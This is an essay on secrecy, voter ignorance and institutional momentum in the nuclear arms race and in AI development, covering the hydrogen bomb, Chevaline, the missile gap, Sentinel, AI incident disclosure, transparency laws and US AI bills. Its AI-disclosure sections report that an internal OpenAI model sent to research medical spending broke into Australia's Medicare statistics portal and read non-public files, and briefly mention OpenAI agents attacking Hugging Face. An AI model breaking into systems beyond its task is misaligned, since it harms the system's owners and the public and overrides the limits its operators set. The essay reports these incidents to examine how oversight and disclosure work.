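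Voters' mistakes about the rival especially help a leader who wants to race, because even a government that follows its voters' wishes has less reason to hold back if its rival is sure to go ahead. The nuclear arms race includes a well-documented case of each kind of ignorance.

### Who decided to build the hydrogen bomb?

President Truman announced in September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Over the next four months, a small group of officials and scientists argued in secret about whether to respond by developing a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful.

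The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. Eight of them met in late October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and all advised against a crash programme. Six wrote that the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to promise not to build it either. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the promise.

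The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. The military chiefs and the chairman of Congress's atomic energy committee wanted it. Truman referred the question to the secretary of state, the secretary of defence and the commission's chairman, and met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he said the United States had no choice, and he announced the decision to proceed the same day.

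The public knew about the debate mainly because a senator let it slip on television in November. The government kept the advisers' report secret until 1974, so voters didn't learn that the government's own scientists had warned of a "weapon of genocide", or that two of them had proposed a way to avoid it. The first full test took place on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election. The commission said nothing until 16 November, when it confirmed only that it had carried out thermonuclear experiments.

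An open debate might not have changed the decision. Polls in early 1950 found large majorities in favour of building the hydrogen bomb, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet one, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. But the people polled had never heard the advisers' case against it. The secrecy also protected less than it seemed to, because Klaus Fuchs, a scientist who attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb in Los Alamos, was a Soviet spy.

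### A British warhead hidden through three elections

Chevaline was a secret project to help the warheads on Britain's Polaris submarines get past the missile defences around Moscow. Edward Heath's Conservative government began developing it in the early 1970s, and the Labour governments of Harold Wilson and James Callaghan continued it. Labour said in its October 1974 manifesto that it had renounced any move towards a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons. Ministers could argue that an improved warhead was not a new generation, but voters could not judge that argument because they did not know about the project.

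Parliament first heard about Chevaline in January 1980, when the Conservative defence secretary, Francis Pym, told the House of Commons that it would cost about £1 billion. An early estimate had been £175 million, though inflation explains part of the rise. Britain had held three general elections between the start of work and Pym's announcement.

An opposition party usually has good reason to expose a government's secrets, because it hopes to win votes. But the leaders of both main parties had approved Chevaline, so neither party could attack the other over it. A voter who suspected something also could not have opposed the project by voting for either party likely to supply the next prime minister.

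Britain had a legitimate reason for some secrecy, since announcing that its missiles might not reach Moscow would have weakened its deterrent. But that reason applies better to technical details than to the cost, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in 1982 that Parliament should have been told about it much sooner.

### Counting Soviet missiles

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American intelligence agencies then tried to predict how many such missiles the Soviets would build.

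| Date of the estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| September 1961, with satellite photographs | 10 to 25 launchers |

The belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles became known as the "missile gap". Later histories commonly say it had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire in 1961.

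In August 1960, the Air Force, which would operate the American land-based missiles built in response, gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles, 200. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, 50. This doesn't prove that the Air Force's analysts were dishonest. They had photographs of only part of the Soviet Union, so they estimated how many missiles its factories could produce, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about how fast the factories were producing them.

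John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in missiles. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because American U-2 spy flights had found little sign of it, but he would not publish the findings. The Soviet Union had tracked the planes on radar since 1956 and shot one down in May 1960, so by the election Moscow could guess more about what the flights had found than American voters knew. Kennedy won the popular vote by less than a fifth of a percentage point, though nobody can tell whether the missile gap decided the election.

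In February 1961, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. His deputy said publicly in October that the United States was ahead. By then, Kennedy had sped up American missile programmes.

### What AI developers learn first

The government knew things that voters didn't in the nuclear cases, but with AI it may know as little as they do. A developer can use a model internally before releasing it, decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and is usually the first to find out that something has gone wrong.

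The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed their criteria, so the fall alone doesn't show that companies had become more secretive. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company with a high score could still have dangerous models.

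A 2026 incident in Australia shows how slowly such information can reach voters. OpenAI had asked an internal model that lacked its public models' usual safeguards to research medical spending. The model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The model gets into the portal and reads non-public files |
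| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the breach in a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports on other incidents |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
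| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 23 November | A minister releases almost 100 pages of emails and texts |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either. It found the breach on 11 August while looking through old test runs for misbehaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), so most of the delay came from poor monitoring. OpenAI said it spent the remaining 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

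The Australian government then added its own delay. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and nine more days passed before the prime minister's office heard. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might go public first. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. A company and a government can therefore both want to control the news, even when each has reason to be angry with the other.

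### What voluntary disclosure can show

The six reports of 16 September came with OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for deciding which incidents to disclose. Misalignment here means model behaviour that the developer didn't intend. Any employee can flag an incident, and internal teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12.

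Complex cases, including incidents that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI has said that its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face would have been one of these cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI has therefore set no deadline for the incidents that matter most to other people. Some delay can be reasonable, since a company may need to warn the victim and fix a security flaw first, but a deadline with exceptions would also allow for that.

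The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also recently reported incidents months after they happened. One of the six cases OpenAI disclosed dated from October 2025.

OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Voters need that number to judge whether AI is getting safer, as they do for near misses with nuclear weapons. They can learn little from a developer's silence. Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers have a serious incident in a given year and half of those disclose it. Of the 90 that say nothing, 10 have had an incident, so voters should put the chance at about 11 percent for each silent developer. A developer that discloses an incident looks far worse, because voters know for certain that it had one. Developers therefore have a reason to stay quiet as long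 as disclosure is optional and nobody checks.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. He also said it had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information." Requiring competitors to report their incidents would benefit a company that already reports its own, but it would also benefit the public.

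### Does a race with China leave no choice?

The US government and AI company leaders now make arguments similar to Truman's reply in 1950. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the government, in its 2025 AI Action Plan, called it "imperative" for the country and its allies to win the AI race, and that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Few voters can check what China is doing, so they rely on people who may benefit from the answer they give.

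There is some evidence of a race. In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop general AI, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites reports that the Bank of China announced a one-trillion-yuan investment and that the government told Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson concludes that two barely controlled races are under way, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

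Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, disagreed in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence came almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. In a news magazine article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

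Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets out much of the evidence for this view. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The government has made no concerted attempt to bring computing power under the central control that a state AGI project would need. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

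A published plan is weak evidence about secret intentions, since no American budget before 1945 mentioned an atomic bomb. Comparing investments is more useful, although a company that spends less can still try to win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude more cautiously that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls than in the nuclear arms race.

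The critics are also less independent of each other than they appear. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues cite that paper and Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier one. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, though the article criticises both companies.

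People who warn of a race have interests too. According to Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan, including in its case for looser copyright rules. The warnings could still be true, but voters should discount them, as they should have discounted the Air Force's missile estimates.

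American officials have also used the same race to justify nearly opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while some of Trump's advisers cited it as a reason for the world, including China, to run on American chips. Being told that the country is in a race therefore doesn't help voters choose between the two policies.

### How talk of a race can make it real

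*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the danger that talk of a race could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even before anyone is clearly racing. If each side's leaders believe the other will go ahead regardless, both have reason to race, and each then appears to have been right about the other.

There is still little direct evidence for this in AI. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the United States published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible. American campaigners face the same difficulty when they argue for rules in the United States.

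A race would also make it harder for voters to discover that their government had made a mistake. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing promotes secrecy, which hampers public debate about the dangers. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to superintelligence to require a fast, secret project without public input. If a government started a race because it was wrong about China, the secrecy would keep voters from seeing evidence that could have helped correct the mistake.

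The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to the idea that AI's course is inevitable. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because its promised benefits and dangers are so large that they draw attention away from every other concern. Governments can use the supposed momentum of the race as an excuse not to act. People who build AI also come to be seen as experts on medicine or schools, while nurses and parents struggle to be heard.

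AI Now's description of existing models as shallow is hard to defend now that one has broken into a government portal without being asked. The institute's point about who counts as an expert doesn't depend on that description. AI Now also argues that warnings about human extinction help the industry by making AI seem all-powerful. The warnings may well have that effect, but voters still need to know whether they are true.

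Even in a real race, the United States would have a choice unless China were certain to continue whatever the United States did. Neither the evidence for a race nor the evidence against it settles whether China is certain to continue.

### When secrecy and discretion serve voters

Some secrets protect voters. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare flaw before the portal went offline on 15 September, criminals could have used them. Most voters would probably agree in advance to let officials keep such details secret for a while.

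Another argument for giving leaders discretion applies even when no enemy is listening. Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts showed in *Leadership and Pandering* (2001) that a leader who knows more than the voters may do what they want even when he thinks it is wrong, because they judge his competence by his decision.

Suppose voters think there is a 60 percent chance that racing is the right policy. Half of all leaders are skilled and always know which policy is right. The other half rely on advice that is right 70 percent of the time. If all of them did what they thought best, the skilled leaders would race 60 percent of the time and the others 54 percent. A voter who saw a leader race would then put the chance that he was skilled at

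0.60 / (0.60 + 0.54) = 52.6 percent.

If a leader held back, a voter would put the chance that he is skilled at only 46.5 percent. An untested challenger has a 50 percent chance of being skilled, so voters keep leaders who race and replace those who hold back. A less skilled leader whose advice favours restraint therefore races to keep his job, even though he thinks restraint is 61 percent likely to be right.

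Leaders have less reason to pander if voters find out before the election whether the policy worked, because a leader who turns out to have been wrong must be unskilled. When the risk is a rare disaster, voters usually won't find out in time, so pandering is most tempting in the kind of decision where a mistake could do the most harm. Leaders can also pander by holding back. If most voters wanted to slow AI down, a president might do so to please them despite sound intelligence that China was about to pull ahead.

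Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that seeing what an official does can even hurt voters if they can't see the results. The official then tries to look competent by doing what people expect.

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole asked who should make such decisions. In their model, officials who don't face re-election are most useful when voters are poorly informed, information is hard to get and results take a long time to appear. All three conditions apply to AI safety and nuclear strategy. But Maskin and Tirole also concluded that elected officials should make the most important decisions, because nobody can remove an unelected official whose aims differ from the public's. A technology race meets the conditions for both conclusions, so the model doesn't settle who should control it.

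The pandering argument supports giving leaders discretion better than it supports secrecy. The leader in the example panders because voters can't see his advice. If he could show them convincing evidence, many might change their minds, and he could do what he thought best without losing votes. The leaders in the model also want the same results as voters, apart from wanting to stay in office. A leader who gains personally from the race could use that discretion to pursue it.

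### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl objected to leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts. He called rule by a wise few "guardianship", an idea that goes back to Plato, and thought the United States had drifted into it in its nuclear policy. In his view, citizens had gone beyond delegating these decisions and had in effect given up control of them.

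Dahl's main point was that the decisions are moral as well as technical. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but has no special authority on how many lives a country may risk to deter an attack. In the hydrogen bomb debate, for example, Oppenheimer's committee and the scientists who favoured the bomb disagreed about much more than physics.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make a similar argument about AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr held that in a democracy, a technologist's job is only to measure a risk, and society decides how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the everyday risks people normally accept. Voters and legislators can debate a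 number like that. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers now both assess the danger and decide how much is tolerable, and use the supposed arms race to justify looser limits.

Dahl's argument shows that experts have no special right to decide, but it doesn't show that voters would decide well. Most Americans, for example, approved of the hydrogen bomb. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl suggested choosing about a thousand citizens at random to study one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. These citizens would know far more about the issue than most voters, but everyone else would have to trust them.

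In *Democracy Declassified* (2014), Michael Colaresi proposed that leaders may keep secrets while they matter for security, but that legislators, journalists and people using freedom of information laws must be able to expose those secrets afterwards. Leaders who expect this have a reason to behave well now, and voters have more reason to believe leaders who say they can't explain their decisions yet.

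The Australian documents are a good example. The minister released them at a senator's request, about two months after the public first heard of the breach, and they showed the government's own delays as well as OpenAI's. The hydrogen bomb papers came out too late for voters to punish anyone. Truman had died more than a year before the government released the advisers' report. Exposure is also of little use if the secret has already led to an irreversible disaster.

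### What transparency laws tell voters

Several governments now require AI developers to disclose more, but much of that information goes only to officials.

| Law or proposal | What the public can read | What goes to officials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety plans, and a report on each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks | Serious incidents, and risks from models used inside the company |
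| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans | Serious incidents, within 72 hours |
| Illinois's HB 3506, a bill introduced in 2025 | Safety plans, and risk assessments every 90 days | Information that developers may leave out of the public versions |
| The European Union's AI Act | A summary of the data used to train each model | Safety evaluations and serious incidents for the most capable models |

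California's law gives voters the most information about individual models before anything goes wrong. But developers write the reports themselves and can remove trade secrets and security details, and the law doesn't require an outside audit. The Illinois bill proposed a yearly audit of whether developers were following their own safety plans. This would give voters more reason to believe the reports, though it wouldn't show whether the plans were good enough.

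Under SB 53, the state must also publish a yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027, without identifying the companies. The anonymity is a limited drawback for voters, because to judge whether their government is controlling the risk, they mostly need to know how many incidents there were and how serious they were.

The larger problem is that SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. It mainly covers cases in which people die or are injured, a catastrophic risk becomes real, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so a similar one might never appear in the yearly total. The law will leave out many near misses, which are the incidents voters could learn most from.

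Europeans can find out more about a model's training data than about its results in tests for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks them to publish summaries of their safety reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The regulator sees much more, which may make AI safer, but voters have little information with which to judge whether the regulator is doing its job.

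These laws mainly cover what private developers know about their own models and barely cover what governments are building. The AI Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government could therefore develop a military AI system as secretly as Britain developed Chevaline, without having to disclose anything under the Act.

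## Why programmes continue after their justification weakens

A race can outlast the reasons for it, even if no leader profits from it. Voters may learn that a rival has fallen behind, or that a technology is more dangerous than officials told them, but they still have to get the government to change its policy. By then an agency runs the programme, firms and towns depend on it, and several bodies may have to agree to stop it.

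### Agencies that defend their missions

In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), Graham Allison and Morton Halperin objected to treating a government as one person with one set of aims. In their account, policy results from bargaining among officials who each see part of the problem. An air force general who advises on a new bomber thinks about both the enemy and his service's mission, and he can sincerely believe that cutting the bomber force would make the country less safe.

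A president who wants to stop a bomber programme first needs to know whether the threat has shrunk, and much of that information comes from the air force. Other services may not criticise the programme, since they will want the air force to stay quiet when their own programmes are reviewed. If the president decides on a cut anyway, the officials who opposed it have to carry it out, and they can ask for more studies or interpret a vague order narrowly.

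Bargaining can also change a programme's purpose without ending it. Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon, described how this happened with missile defence in 1967. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought a defence against Soviet missiles would only speed up the arms race, but the military chiefs and powerful members of Congress wanted one. Lyndon Johnson settled on a small system, which McNamara publicly justified as protection against China.

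Stephen Krasner replied to this school of thought in 1972 that presidents appoint the heads of agencies and choose whose advice to hear. He argued that agencies get their way mostly where the president isn't paying attention. He also worried that blaming the bureaucracy excuses elected leaders for things they could have stopped. His warning to voters is fair, because they can vote out a president who lets a general have his way, even though they can't remove the general themselves.

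### Money already spent

Past spending can be a sound reason to continue a programme because it reduces the cost of finishing it. For example, a government might have spent $60 billion on a missile that will be worth $40 billion to the country when it is ready. If finishing it would cost another $50 billion, the government should stop, because it cannot recover the $60 billion either way. If finishing it would cost only $30 billion, the government should continue, even though it should not have started a project with a total cost of $90 billion.

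People also give weight to money already spent. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested this in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985) by asking people to imagine running an aircraft company. The company could spend $1 million on a plane that radar can't detect, but a competitor was already selling a better one. Of those told that the project was 90 percent complete, 85 percent chose to spend the money, compared with only 17 percent of those told that it had not started.

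Politicians have a further reason to continue a programme, because cancelling it makes past spending an obvious waste that voters can blame on someone. Continuing is especially tempting with a nuclear missile, because if nobody ever fires it, voters can't tell whether it kept the peace or was never needed.

### Supporters that spending creates

Path dependence means that early choices make it increasingly hard to choose differently later. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson illustrated it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. After one red draw, the chance of red next time is two in three, and after five in a row it is six in seven. The early draws are random but have a large effect on the final mix.

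Spending on a weapons programme creates supporters who make further spending more likely. A weapons contract brings workers to a town, and the town builds schools for their children. The contractor can now pay for lobbyists, and the local member of Congress seeks a seat on the committee that funds the weapon. Opponents who try again ten years later face people who have gained a stake in the programme since the first vote. Pierson thought politics was more prone to this self-reinforcement than markets, partly because those who gain power can use it to change the rules in their favour.

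The theory is better at explaining why a programme survived than at predicting which programmes will survive. In 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after spending about $2 billion and digging miles of tunnel. Its construction jobs were mostly in one state, which may have left it with too few defenders.

### Veto points and the status quo

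If five bodies must each approve a change, and each does so 70 percent of the time independently of the others, the change passes with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17 percent.

With two bodies, it would pass 49 percent of the time. With five, it would have an even chance of passing only if each body approved it 87 percent of the time.

Real bodies don't decide independently. If all five always agreed, the change would pass 70 percent of the time, and the number of bodies would make no difference. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis therefore considered both the number of bodies and how far apart their aims are.

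Suppose the current speed of AI development is 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and any change needs the agreement of three bodies whose ideal speeds are 3, 5 and 9. Each body accepts a change only if it brings the speed closer to its ideal. The body that wants 9 will reject any speed below 8, so the speed stays between 8 and 10 even though the other two want to cut it by half or more. Adding a fourth body that wants 6 would not change this range, but adding one that wants 10 would prevent any slowdown.

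Veto points favour whatever happens when nobody acts. Money for weapons runs out unless Congress renews it, so in principle veto points should favour restraint. But Congress funds defence through very large bills, which few members will block to stop a single missile. Veto points favour AI companies more directly, because these companies don't need a vote in Congress to train their next model.

### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

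The scientists who built the first atomic bombs feared above all that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, Alsos, an Allied intelligence mission, found papers in Strasbourg belonging to the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. He later recalled telling an American officer, with relief, that the United States would not have to use its own. The officer answered that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

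Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, heard late in 1944 from the team's leader, James Chadwick, that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union, but he showed that parts of their file were false. They let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. He left on Christmas Eve, and his departure started no debate because hardly anyone knew the reason.

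The physicist Robert Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos about what the bomb would mean for civilisation. By his account, Robert Oppenheimer argued that the world should know about the weapon before countries founded the United Nations, and the people at the meeting went back to work convinced. Wilson later regretted that he had not thought of leaving when Germany surrendered in May 1945.

In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat described why his colleagues kept working on the bomb. Many wanted to see whether the theory was right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

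Officials had reasons to continue the Manhattan Project that did not depend on Germany. In September 1944, two months before the Allies found evidence in Strasbourg that Germany had no bomb, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

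The money already spent was another reason to continue. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the war mobilisation office, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no certainty that the project would produce a bomb. He expected relentless investigation if it failed. When Roosevelt received a proposal for an outside review, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, responded with a list of the eminent scientists already on the project. Those scientists could judge whether the bomb would work but were not neutral about whether to finish it.

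Inertia therefore explains only part of what happened. With Japan still fighting, a fresh review might well have ended in the same decision. But nobody had decided in advance what news about Germany would be a reason to stop, so nobody had to consider stopping when the news came from Strasbourg.

### The Sentinel missile

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos across Montana, North Dakota, Wyoming, Nebraska and Colorado. The Air Force wants to replace them with a new missile, the Sentinel. Northrop Grumman won the development contract in 2020 as the only bidder, after Boeing withdrew.

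In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that the cost per Sentinel missile had risen by at least 37 percent. That triggered the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to cancel a programme with such an overrun unless it certifies, among other things, that the programme is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do the job. The Pentagon certified the Sentinel that July. It put the total cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent above the 2020 estimate, and blamed most of the increase on silos, cables and command centres. It also withdrew approval for the main development phase until the Air Force had restructured the programme.

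Cancellation would have faced strong opposition in the Senate. Senators from the missile states and from Utah, where much of the engineering takes place, work together as the ICBM Coalition. During the review, Jon Tester of Montana chaired the Senate subcommittee that drafts the defence budget, and Deb Fischer of Nebraska was the senior Republican on the subcommittee for nuclear forces. For years, Congress has barred the Air Force from deploying fewer than 400 land-based missiles. In 2014, after pressure from these senators, the Pentagon kept 50 emptied silos in working order instead of closing them.

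The senators' support meant that an official who doubted the programme could expect a fight with the people who controlled the Pentagon's money. But that support may not have decided the outcome in 2024. The Pentagon has long held that it needs missiles on land as well as on submarines and bombers, and the senators may sincerely agree.

The plan has changed a great deal since the certification. The Air Force had intended to reuse the old silos, but in October 2026 it announced that this approach "could not be carried forward" and that it would build new ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*. The notice did not include a cost estimate. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that new cost figures weren't ready in September either, so the $141 billion estimate predates the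 decision on new silos.

Work on the Sentinel missile still continues. *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*, in Defense Daily, reported in September that the Pentagon might approve the main development phase again in December, and that the first test flight would take place in June 2027. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reported that the first missiles were expected to enter service in the early 2030s. The new environmental review is not due to finish until spring 2028. By then, the government may have spent money on the missile for several more years without having finished assessing its silos, and cancelling it will look even more wasteful.

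The urgency is also less clear than it was. The Pentagon argued in 2024 that starting again would keep the ageing Minuteman in service longer. In 2025, though, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Air Force might have to keep some Minuteman missiles until 2050 even with the Sentinel under way. The old missiles will be harder to maintain by then, but if they can last that long, the government has more time to consider alternatives than it once claimed.

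### What ties governments to fast AI development

There is a partial measure of how much the American economy depends on AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4 percent of the economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 percent of its growth. The figure covers only six months, and it overstates the country's dependence on AI because the category includes ordinary software and the United States imports much of the equipment.

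Trump sees AI as driving the American stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value in the days after Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026. Most American adults own shares, directly or through funds, so a fall of that size affects many people outside the industry. But investors were reacting to a scandal at one company, so the fall is weak evidence of how a safety law would affect share prices.

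The economic cost of restraint depends on how much investment a rule holds back, which neither number measures. If AI investment adds one percentage point to yearly growth and a law on outside audits delays 5 percent of that investment, growth falls by 0.05 points. A pause that stopped all of it for a year would lower growth by the full point. Politicians who cite the size of the industry as a reason to reject any rule treat an audit requirement as if it would reduce growth as much as a pause.

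Military commitments are measurable too, although frontier AI is a small part of them. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For the 2026 financial year, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other vehicles. Armed forces that train their staff on one company's models may later find it hard to stop using those models, but this is a prediction based on path dependence, and these sums don't establish it.

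Governments also provide land and permits. In 2025, the Energy Department chose four federal sites for AI data centres and new power supplies, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the government built to enrich uranium for the Manhattan Project. Counties that plan their roads and tax revenue around a data centre gain a reason to keep it busy, as missile towns did. However, the local votes of November 2026 show that many communities do not want one.

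Governments mostly assert the link to national strategy without demonstrating it. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trump presented his order against state AI laws as a way to keep pace with China. The order targeted laws that conflicted with American "AI dominance". Nobody has measured how far a state safety law would set the country back against China. Such language can still constrain a government, because an official who asks for a slower pace after years of it has to explain why dominance no longer matters.

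### AI bills in Congress before and after the midterms

The demand for AI rules reached Congress well before the election. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel a recess and vote on safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). By then, the most developed proposal had spent the summer in committees.

The package began in June as a 269-page draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They split it up because a single bill might have gone to eight House committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Eleven parts cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor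 vote on the whole package in December.

The original FRONTIER Act covered developers that train the largest models. They would have to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to outside review. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan's post-election outline of 19 November would let federal law override only weaker state laws, require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. The stronger bill may therefore have lost its most important Republican.

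| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside audits and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan is still talking to Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and possible limits on the pace of development | House discussion draft with a Republican co-author, Celeste Maloy |
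| MONITOR Act | A licence before a company may release an advanced model | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency has rules in place | In both houses since September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A duty to keep AI systems stoppable, and federal power to order a shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |

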